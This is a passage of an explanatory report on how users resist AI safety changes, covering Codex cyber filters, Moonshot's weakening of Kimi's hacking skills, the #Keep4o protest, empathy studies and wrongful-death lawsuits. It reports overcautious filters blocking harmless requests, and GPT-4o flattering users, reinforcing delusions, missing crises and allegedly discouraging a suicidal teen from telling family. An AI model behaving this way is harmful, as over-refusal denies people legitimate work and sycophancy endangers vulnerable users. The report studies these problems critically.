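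Professional users resisted safety filters in the same way. Programmers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported dozens of false positives on the software site GitHub, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a developer's blog. Codex sent flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and displayed a notice. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests until the user got verified or the restriction expired. This rule is hard on busy people because the number of flags depends partly on how much someone uses Codex. If 0.5% of harmless requests were flagged, someone who sent 200 a day would get one flag a day on average.

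OpenAI then offered verified users more permissive models. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* reported that OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April for people in the highest tiers of the scheme. According to *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (2026), its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, refused defensive work less often but still would not write malware for actual use. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI forbids them to share their access with customers. People outside the scheme gained less. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) still described false alarms as an "occupational hazard" for security engineers, though it also reported that OpenAI was changing how Codex approved such work.

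Anthropic runs separate access schemes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, but when Anthropic launched it in September, only a set of American organisations could use it. A biologist in Nairobi with a legitimate reason to ask about toxins had to use a weaker model. Independent researchers may also find it harder than a large company's staff to prove that their work is legitimate.

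A job title also doesn't show what someone intends to do. That same month, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Verification makes a dangerous request less likely, but a malicious expert who passes the check gets a better tool than a malicious amateur. Labs therefore have a reason to keep monitoring verified users and refusing the worst requests from anyone.

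### Moonshot trains part of the skill away

The Chinese lab Moonshot AI took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which would let people run it without the company's filters and identity checks, so it tried to make the model itself worse at hacking.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, and traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security material and tasks included. Moonshot tested both versions by having them write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each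 flaw.

The uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the skills therefore reversed about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It also put Kimi behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Kimi became slightly less competitive, but an attacker who wanted the extra skill could download DeepSeek's model.

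Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing an open model that extended what attackers could do anywhere, and that Kimi remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It argued that defenders need open models too, for instance to check old software that nobody has reviewed. Moonshot also had a political reason to look responsible, because Washington was pressing it over its alleged use of banned chips. The comparison is still unusually candid, and Maier suggests asking other developers for the same figures.

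The response was mild. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, focused on the model's high ranking and on allegations about paid influencers. Maier argued that the cut was too small, since 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. Users had little reason to object, because nobody outside Moonshot had used the 90.5% version and the reduced version was still much better than the model they already had.

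Removing training material also produces no false positives in the usual sense, because the model fails a little more often instead of refusing legitimate requests or displaying a notice. A security engineer can't easily tell a deliberate gap from an ordinary weakness. The gap affects attackers and defenders alike, with no exemption for verified users. Moonshot has since released the weights of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* for download on the sharing site Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute had already warned that the growing hacking ability of open models was "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported.

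### Better evidence and an easier exit

Professional users' complaints about safety filters are often easier to check than those of users who relied on a model for emotional support. Almost anyone can judge whether a filter should have blocked a request to explain a blood test. Someone who says that GPT-4o helped them through depression may be right, but a stranger can't check that by reading one answer. Professionals can also collect and count their cases, as Codex users did on GitHub.

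Their evidence is one-sided, though. People publish the silliest refusals and have no reason to publish the sensible ones, and they never see the dangerous requests that a looser filter would let through. Labs see more of those requests but rarely publish figures. Even many absurd refusals show only that a filter makes mistakes, not that its threshold is wrong.

Professionals can also leave more easily. A programmer can often switch models by changing a setting, whereas Replika's users could not take their partners to another app. This makes professionals' threats to leave believable, and a lab that charges per request loses money as soon as a customer sends one elsewhere.

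Switching labs helps less when the leading labs all restrict the same subjects. A security researcher who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI will face another filter and another application form. Researchers can avoid both by using open models such as Kimi, and as those models improve, a closed lab risks losing more business by keeping a wide safety margin.

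## Why do users fight model changes, and are they right?

Outsiders can't easily check a complaint that a new model has lost its warmth, so they tend to mock it or take it on trust. Researchers have now collected tens of thousands of posts from people who opposed such changes, and one study has tested whether the newer models became less empathic. People seem to object for at least three reasons: they have lost a way of working, they miss a companion, or they resent having had no say.

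### What the protesters wrote

Lai studied 1,482 English posts on X from the first days of the #Keep4o protest, 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and labeled it using ten overlapping codes. About 27% showed relational attachment, 13% showed instrumental dependency and 6% showed both. One person who ran a creative business called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow". Another had a companion named Rui and wrote that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o.

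Nearly three in five posts fitted none of the ten codes, so although attachment was the most common stated motive, most posts didn't express it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific people could shift these percentages noticeably. The sample also leaves out people who minded the change but said nothing.

Wu's larger collection of posts covers eight months and 38 languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, to sort the posts according to written definitions Wu supplied. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

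| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Wu also found 27,560 posts that demanded something specific. Of these, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted it to restore or keep access to GPT-4o. About a fifth objected to interventions such as routing, and another fifth wanted more control over which model they used. Only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy. Posts that made demands but didn't ask for access outnumbered those that asked only for access by three to one, so OpenAI could not have satisfied the whole movement just by restoring the model.

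These percentages are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Wu has so far published checks only for the reasons, not the demands. Those checks used 200 posts and one human coder, who agreed moderately well with a panel of five models. The campaign published its own analysis of 61,846 posts in May 2026, the same number Wu collected, so the two analyses probably share a dataset and may not be independent. Wu also points out that a stated reason isn't necessarily a motive. After months of ridicule, someone who misses a companion may find it easier to write about accountability.

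### Reactance is different from grief

*Reactance* is the urge to resist what feels like a loss of freedom and to get that freedom back. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. It predicts that people will object to losing an option even if they rarely used it, and more strongly when someone openly imposes the loss.

Users who grieve for a model miss the model itself. Suppose OpenAI restored GPT-4o to the menu but had changed its personality. A subscriber who mainly resented losing the choice might be satisfied and never open it. A subscriber who had lost a companion would still miss that companion. They would also grieve if the model had disappeared because OpenAI went bankrupt, even though nobody had chosen to take it away.

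To look for signs of reactance, Lai used software to search the posts for words about lost choice, rights and grief. Of the posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the others. The language of grief was about equally common in the most coercive posts (12.9%) and in those with little or no mention of lost choice (13.6%). One would expect this pattern if anger at being forced and sadness at loss were separate reactions.

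However, the most coercive group had only 31 posts, so the 51.6% is 16 posts. Even if 31 different people wrote them, the true share could plausibly be between about 35% and 68%. Another 41 posts said in milder words that OpenAI had removed a choice, and they mentioned rights no more often than the rest. The explanation may therefore be that people who already think in terms of rights are more likely to write "forced". Lai treats the result as suggestive, which seems right.

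Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app, around the time its developer shut it down. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them experienced the shutdown as a complex emotional event, and often as a literal or metaphorical death. People who saw their companion as an idea or a set of data could cope by trying to "reincarnate" it on another service, while people who thought it existed only in that app had to mourn it.

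Lai argues that #Keep4o users mostly belonged to the second group, since many believed that only GPT-4o could be their companion. That would explain why they fought for the model instead of moving elsewhere. Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, though people who had happily moved elsewhere had little reason to keep using the hashtag. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who did move their companions to other platforms, or who wrote standing instructions to protect a companion's personality from updates.

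Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates, Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and the launch of GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports the results, which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Among posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

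The larger rise at Replika makes sense, because the app sold intimacy and the update removed it. De Freitas cautions that the study measured words rather than clinical conditions, and that Reddit users are not typical. The mix of people posting may also have changed, since an unpopular update prompts people who normally only read to post. A forum can therefore become much gloomier even if its members' moods change less.

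Do and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing many events. They compiled 30 changes at 19 companion platforms and general chatbots, and analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of the changes. To separate the effects of the changes from those of other events that week, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes began. Several of the increases were larger when the change cut off the relationship itself or when the company gave users little help with the transition.

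This is better evidence that abrupt changes can hurt people. It probably overstates how much a typical change hurts, because Do and colleagues included most kinds of change only if the record showed that users had reacted badly. They also measured whole communities, so they can't tell whether the people writing about suicide had lost a companion.

Hoping for a reversal may prolong users' distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of several companion communities, found that people who thought the platform could undo a change got stuck in long cycles of trying to fix it, while people who ended the relationship themselves, clearly and for good, found closure more easily. Reactance and grief can then reinforce each other, because someone who believes that enough pressure will bring a companion back has a reason to keep protesting instead of letting go.

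### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many #Keep4o users said that GPT-4o understood them and that its successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, each with ten scripted messages from a user confiding in a chatbot. Eight were about mental health and six about companionship, and they included a panic attack, a recent bereavement and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of GPT-5), which gave them 2,100 answers. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six measures.

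| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were too small to distinguish from chance, but the other two changes were statistically clear. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing that someone was in danger, but it was also more likely to give advice that, under the scoring rules, should come only from professionals. In the panic attack conversation, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

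GPT-4o's most worrying result doesn't show up in its average scores. In the second and third messages of the self-harm conversation, its score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6, and in two of the five runs it missed the crisis altogether. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o usually recovered later in the conversation, but a teenager might give up after two bad answers.

Keeman and Keeman have a theory about why users felt a loss that the scores don't show. GPT-4o's answers varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and people remember the best moments of an experience better than the average ones. A few very perceptive replies could make GPT-4o seem more understanding, while a missed crisis went unnoticed. Keeman and Keeman didn't ask any users about this, and their own figures fit the theory imperfectly. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more than GPT-4o's, but nobody campaigned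 to save it. They reply that few people used o4-mini for personal conversations.

The study is weak evidence against the users' complaint. It tested GPT-5-mini, while the people who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 were mostly comparing it with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It accessed GPT-4o through the API, apparently using the standard version instead of the later one ChatGPT users had grown fond of. The researchers told every model to "be warm", which may have reduced the difference users were complaining about. Average scores were nearly 9 out of 10, which left little room for any model to score higher.

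The study's judge is also a problem, because a company founded by one of the researchers makes it and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. Human evaluators evidently notice some difference between the models, since those hired by Surge AI described GPT-4o as a friend and GPT-5 as a professional. The study defines empathy as recognising and responding to feelings. A model could do that as well as GPT-4o and still be less playful, affectionate or flattering, and users may be calling all of those qualities empathy.

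The safety results are more useful because other evidence partly agrees with them. OpenAI's clinicians and the Stanford psychiatrists also found that the newer models handled mental health better. But newer models aren't necessarily safer in every respect. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* reports a test by the AI company Hugging Face with more than 350 prompts. When users shared vulnerabilities, GPT-5 advised them to talk to a human half as often as o3, an older OpenAI model. That comparison doesn't involve GPT-4o, but it is a reason to doubt any company that presents a replacement as an all-round safety improvement.

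### The users' best case

Some users seem to benefit. Scientific American describes an early study of posts about Replika in which many people said the app helped with an existing mental health condition or made them feel less alone. Several preferred it to their friends because it listened and didn't judge. Participants in another study practised difficult conversations with a chatbot before having them with people such as a supervisor, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient.

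Disabled users have a more specific argument. An autistic person might use a chatbot to work out whether a colleague's email is angry, and rely on it answering in a familiar way. A replacement that suits most people better could be useless for this. #Keep4o Community (2026), the campaign's case file, cites a survey of 645 people by researchers Duchesne and Xu. Of the disabled respondents, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential accessibility aid, and 95% of those with a relevant condition who had tried other models said none could replace it.

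The argument is stronger than these figures. Like the campaign's figures on routing, they probably come mostly from people already committed to GPT-4o, since every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it failed to meet their accessibility needs. The file compares the benefits with those of antidepressants because use of the model accounted for 8% to 12% of the variation in people's answers. But this is a correlation and doesn't show what GPT-4o caused, whereas researchers test what antidepressants cause by giving some patients a placebo. Still, even if only a few hundred people depended on the model in this way, a better average score for its replacement would not help them.

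Another argument is that adults should be free to make their own choices. A companion user quoted in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) said, "We're lonely, not stupid". Adults are allowed to drink, gamble or stay with an unsuitable partner, and most people don't want a company to decide who or what may comfort them. Users also know things about their lives that OpenAI doesn't. Someone housebound, for example, may realistically have nobody to talk to in the evening except a chatbot.

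The complaint about stigma supports this. About 13% of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand objected to people calling users addicted or deluded, or dismissing them in similar ways. If a company treats attachment as a symptom, it can dismiss anything an attached user says, even when the user is right. Mockery also makes the evidence worse, because people who expect to be laughed at are less likely to tell a friend or a researcher how they use a chatbot, including when it's going badly.

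Some users suspect that companies cite safety to justify changes made to save money. Do and colleagues found that safety or regulation featured in 15 of the 30 changes they studied, commercial or organisational reasons in 11, and product development in 5, with some overlap. But they relied on the reasons that companies gave or the press reported, so they would have counted a cost-saving change under safety if the company had successfully passed it off as a safety measure.

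The suspicion that labs use safety as an excuse to cut costs doesn't fit GPT-4o well. Safety routing could send people's messages to a reasoning model, which usually costs more to run because it generates a long chain of intermediate text before answering. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February, it publicly cited low use, while anonymous insiders talked about harm. If the insiders were telling the truth, OpenAI used a business reason to cover a safety one, and users still had cause to complain that it wasn't frank with them.

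### What the users' case leaves out

The campaign has collected more than 1,300 testimonies from people whom GPT-4o helped. People whom the model drew into delusions are unlikely to contribute, and people who died can't. In one of the conversations Keeman and Keeman wrote, a lonely retiree gradually comes to depend on the chatbot. By the eighth message, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis had dropped from 10 to 4, while its empathy scores across the study stayed high. A real person in that position might have found the conversation kind and recommended the model to others.

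Users' testimonies can be honest and still be weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. If GPT-4o comforted 10,000 people for every one it seriously harmed, almost every story about it would be positive. Whether those odds are acceptable is partly a moral question. The argument that users should be free to choose applies best to people who know the risk and accept it, but few users could have known how often GPT-4o failed to recognize that someone was in crisis.

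People may also misjudge how chatbots affect them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to using AI.

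This is surprising because 84% of the participants mostly used AI for productivity. They described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. People rarely think of asking a colleague about a spreadsheet as socializing, so someone could honestly say that ChatGPT had no effect on their social life and be wrong. The campaign reports that 75% of its respondents felt their human connections improved while they had stable access to GPT-4o. After this experiment, it's hard to accept that figure without evidence beyond the respondents' memories.

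But the participants had agreed to stop and knew they could start again, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who lose a companion against their will. The average may also not hold for isolated people who had nobody else to ask.

The evidence on isolated people is mixed. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports a Stanford study of Character.AI users, which suggested that chatbot companionship may reinforce loneliness in people with few social ties. Do and colleagues add that these people were more likely to use the chatbot mainly for company, and that this use was associated with lower well-being. The chatbot may not be the cause, since unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

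Some heavy users recognize their dependence on a chatbot. Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who spoke to Semafor for *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, considers herself married to a companion that runs on ChatGPT. With help from a human therapist, she is trying to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight, which is still as long as a working day.

Labs aren't necessarily better judges than their users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that companies typically train models to win approval in short exchanges, although people use them for months. Features that appeal at first might stop helping, or do harm, over that time. The training encouraged users to like such features. OpenAI's own testing also missed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. Users' limited knowledge of long-term effects is a good reason to measure those effects, but it doesn't entitle a lab to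 assume it already knows them.

The argument from freedom also covers only the person who chooses. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* mentions people who say that a chatbot seemed to trigger or worsen a relative's psychotic episode by reinforcing delusions. It also cites a 2024 Johns Hopkins University study in which people who had used flattering chatbots became more irritable when others contradicted them. This evidence is weak, because a relative can't tell whether the illness would have taken the same course without the chatbot, and irritability in a study doesn't show that chatbots damage marriages. But a wife whose husband believes a chatbot over his doctor never agreed to the risk and can't opt out of it by cancelling a subscription.

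### What can users fairly claim?

A subscriber buys access to a service for a month or a year and can reasonably expect to get what the company advertised, to know which model is answering, and to receive the notice the company promised. OpenAI broke at least the spirit of its promise of "plenty of notice", and its users were right to say so whether or not GPT-4o was dangerous.

Lai argues that when a company deliberately gives a model a companion-like personality, it can't treat removing the model as a purely technical swap and owes users some care in how the relationship ends. This argument applies more clearly to Replika, which sold romantic partners, than to OpenAI, which sold a general assistant. Yet OpenAI knew by August 2025 that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, and it kept charging them for six more months.

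Some users go further and claim rights in the model because they helped create their companion through months of conversation. That is a good argument for letting them keep the conversations and instructions they helped write, but a poor one for making OpenAI run GPT-4o indefinitely. Each user shaped one companion, but the model's faults affect everyone who uses it, and OpenAI would be responsible for the harm.

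Even when users have no right to a model, their complaints may be evidence that a company has made a bad change. A complaint is stronger evidence if it is much more common after bad changes than after good ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that users post about their grief after 90% of bad changes to AI companions and 80% of good ones. Someone who thought a change was equally likely to be good or bad should then raise the probability that it was bad from 50% to only 53% after seeing such posts. Now suppose users report that the model answering them isn't the one named in the menu in 60% of cases where a company has hidden a switch, and in 2% of cases where it hasn't. Those reports should raise the probability of a hidden switch from 50% to about 97%.

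By this standard, the #Keep4o users were most convincing about honesty, because other people could check their claims about routing and short notice. Complaints about lost work, blocked harmless requests and deleted conversations are also good evidence when people can show what happened. Most of these complaints are about how a company made a change, and it can often fix the problem without giving up the safety gain.

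Grief, talk of a model's "soul" and the size of a hashtag are much weaker evidence that users are right, since people also grieve for harmful companions and a few thousand persistent accounts can fill a hashtag. Anger at being forced to accept a change isn't much better evidence by itself, since drivers felt the same anger about a device that got more of them to wear seat belts. It becomes a real objection when the company could have offered a choice without leaving the harm in place. A company could let a novelist choose a blunter or gentler editor, for example, but letting a person in the middle of a delusion choose the model that agrees with them would leave the harm in place.

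Users' distress is a harm caused by the change, even when it isn't evidence about whether the change was justified. If expressions of suicidal thoughts rise after an AI companion disappears, as Do and colleagues found, a company that removes one for safety may create a new danger while reducing an old one, and it should plan for both.

Users complain that newer models can't do what GPT-4o did. Whether they are right remains open, but a lab could test it fairly cheaply. It could show former GPT-4o users unlabelled answers from the old and new models to the kinds of requests they make, including the tasks that disabled users describe, and ask which they prefer. If they couldn't tell the models apart, the coldness they perceive in newer models would probably come from knowing that GPT-4o was gone. If they consistently picked GPT-4o, clinicians could review the same answers and judge whether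 users were choosing better help or just more agreement.

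## What decides whether a lab gives in?

A lab may reject a sound complaint or give in to a weak one, because it weighs the consequences of each choice as well as the complaint's merits. Lost subscriptions, competition and growth targets push it to undo an unpopular safety change. Lawsuits, regulators and its own staff, advisers and investors may push it to keep the change. OpenAI faced both kinds of pressure between August 2025, when it restored GPT-4o, and February 2026, when it retired the model from ChatGPT.

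### "Code Orange"

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent message to all of OpenAI's employees. Four people who could read the company's internal chat described the message to the New York Times. Turley wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, which included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

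Sam Altman announced that same month that ChatGPT could act like a friend again. OpenAI had a reason besides growth to relax its restrictions, since GPT-5 handled mental health crises better than GPT-4o. But the head of ChatGPT also told the whole company that month that its safer model was a commercial problem, and gave it less than three months to win more users. It isn't clear whether this happened before or after Altman's announcement.

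The target of 5% more daily users may help explain why OpenAI kept some concessions, such as making its newer models friendlier, but withdrew others, such as access to GPT-4o. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026. Keeping all of them would have done little to meet the target, whereas a friendlier default model could appeal to everyone.

OpenAI had already put usage figures ahead of a safety warning once. In April 2025, it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, despite the doubts of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, after tests found that the update made users more likely to return daily. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it went back to the March version rather than an earlier one to keep March's improvements in maths, science and coding.

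OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It often does, but someone who asks for a recipe and someone who confides in the chatbot for ten hours each count as one daily user. In a study by OpenAI and MIT, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more, but a company that tracks only how many people return can't tell whether it is helping them.

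### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, two weeks after the company had restored GPT-4o to all paying users. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested that Raine call a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. His parents claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, they would have to prove that a product defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI had been careless.

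OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by the end of November. In late January 2026, the same week OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the California cases. There were 13 of these cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one court handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, above all whether GPT-4o was a defective product.

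*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the cases. Five of the eight concern people who died, aged 16 to 48. Other plaintiffs across the coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or made their mental health worse.

MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join these cases. One is from the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, and the others are from two people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. There seems to have been no trial so far and no ruling on whether GPT-4o was defective.

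Florida has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in late October, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive.

In a separate case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it harder to claim that it didn't know about GPT-4o's general faults. It admitted in early August 2025 that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion and dependency, replaced it three days later, and then brought it back. Lawyers for anyone harmed after the model returned could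 use this sequence against the company. OpenAI could answer that knowing about a fault in a model is different from knowing that a particular user is in danger.

The suits therefore gave OpenAI a much stronger reason to retire GPT-4o in February than it had in August, before the Raines sued. This doesn't prove that OpenAI retired the model because of the suits, but it did take them seriously, since in March it told investors they were among the biggest risks to its business.

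### Adult mode

OpenAI's rule against sexual content grew out of an earlier dispute over the companion app Replika. In 2020 Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some of its users were distraught when it began charging for erotic messages. OpenAI's staff argued about whether to keep supplying it. Some thought the risk to vulnerable people was too great, and others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

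In August 2025, Altman told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI hadn't added a "sex bot avatar", which he said would increase growth but conflict with the company's long-term goals. That October, he promised to lift ChatGPT's ban on erotica for adult users in December. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reports that after the promise the investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out, and thought parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT at all. Altman said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films.

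OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to early 2026. In March it delayed the launch again to concentrate on more important work, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relays the newspaper's account of what went wrong.

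Engineers had trouble getting models to write sexual material after training them to avoid it. When they trained on datasets that included such material, the models also described illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. The software for guessing users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. The reported figure doesn't separate children mistaken for adults from adults mistaken for children, but if the software took 10% of children for adults, 100,000 of every million children using ChatGPT would get access. OpenAI could mistake fewer children for adults by mistaking more adults for children, but it would then deny the feature to many adults after promising it to them.

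OpenAI's outside advisers feared that erotic conversations would deepen unhealthy attachments, and one warned of creating a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees couldn't see how the work served the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. That is plausible, but OpenAI also closed its video generator, Sora, that week and was shifting its effort towards business software, so it might have dropped adult mode without any opposition. Breaking the promise of adult mode was also easier than removing GPT-4o, because nobody had used adult mode yet and so no one would lose a companion.

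OpenAI had still not released adult mode by September 2026. The Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) ("ChatGPT considers allowing an adult content option") that OpenAI had set no date and that the existing restrictions still applied. OpenAI has said it wants long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In August it began rolling out a stricter mode for teenagers and trying to enrol them automatically, according to Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026). Better age detection would remove one obstacle to adult mode, but it wouldn't address the advisers' worry about adults who become attached to ChatGPT.

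### Which boycotts win concessions

Research on many protests is better evidence of what works than one company's decisions. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King studied American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 that major national newspapers had reported. About a quarter of the companies conceded something. They were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of press attention, and that attention had a stronger effect if the company's reputation had recently fallen.

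A follow-up study, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), examined what makes a boycott damaging. It covered 133 boycotts of 189 companies, 177 of which had enough data to analyse. Over the day activists announced a boycott and the day after, the company's shares fell on average 0.46% further than King estimated from how they normally moved with the market. Boycotts by the largest organisations got more than ten times as much further media coverage as those by informal groups, and celebrity support and public demonstrations also increased coverage. None of these features had a measurable effect on the initial fall in the share price, which depended more on the company.

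King says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that a typical boycott has little effect on sales, partly because people keep buying what they are used to and partly because the protesters may never have been customers. Press attention predicts a boycott's success better than the number of signatures on a petition. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that in later work by King and two colleagues, about 22% of 210 boycotts of large companies ended with the company giving in.

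These rates are probably too high for user protests in general, because King's sample included only boycotts that a national newspaper had covered, and most protests never get that coverage. Religious groups' grievances were the most common cause, at 23%, while problems with a consumer product accounted for only 9%. The research therefore covers few people who wanted a company to bring back something they enjoyed using.

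Chatbot users also differ from the typical boycotter because they may be paying customers. A vegetarian who boycotts a chain of chicken restaurants doesn't reduce its sales, but #Keep4o's supporters included people who paid OpenAI every month and could cancel in a few minutes. Lost sales should therefore matter more to a lab than they did to most of King's companies. A lab can also count cancellations almost immediately, so it will soon know if the threatened cancellations haven't happened.

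The part about publicity fits August 2025 well. OpenAI gave way in about a day, during its most closely watched launch of the year, when the press was reporting many complaints. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reported King's advice that admired companies concede early, before the coverage grows. But the companies King studied could often escape bad publicity by giving the boycotters what they wanted. By February 2026, OpenAI could not do that, because keeping GPT-4o would have pleased the campaigners but led to a new round of stories about the people who had died.

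### Why a few people can outweigh millions

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake often organise better than large groups with little at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety change gives 99 million users slightly better advice, worth $1 a month to each, and takes away something worth $40 a month to each of 1 million attached users. Users as a whole are better off, because the gains come to $99 million a month and the losses to $40 million. But if contacting the lab takes $5 worth of time and trouble, only the attached users have a reason to do it. The lab may hear from a million angry people and nobody else. To learn what its customers think, it has to ask the quiet ones too, for instance by surveying a random sample.

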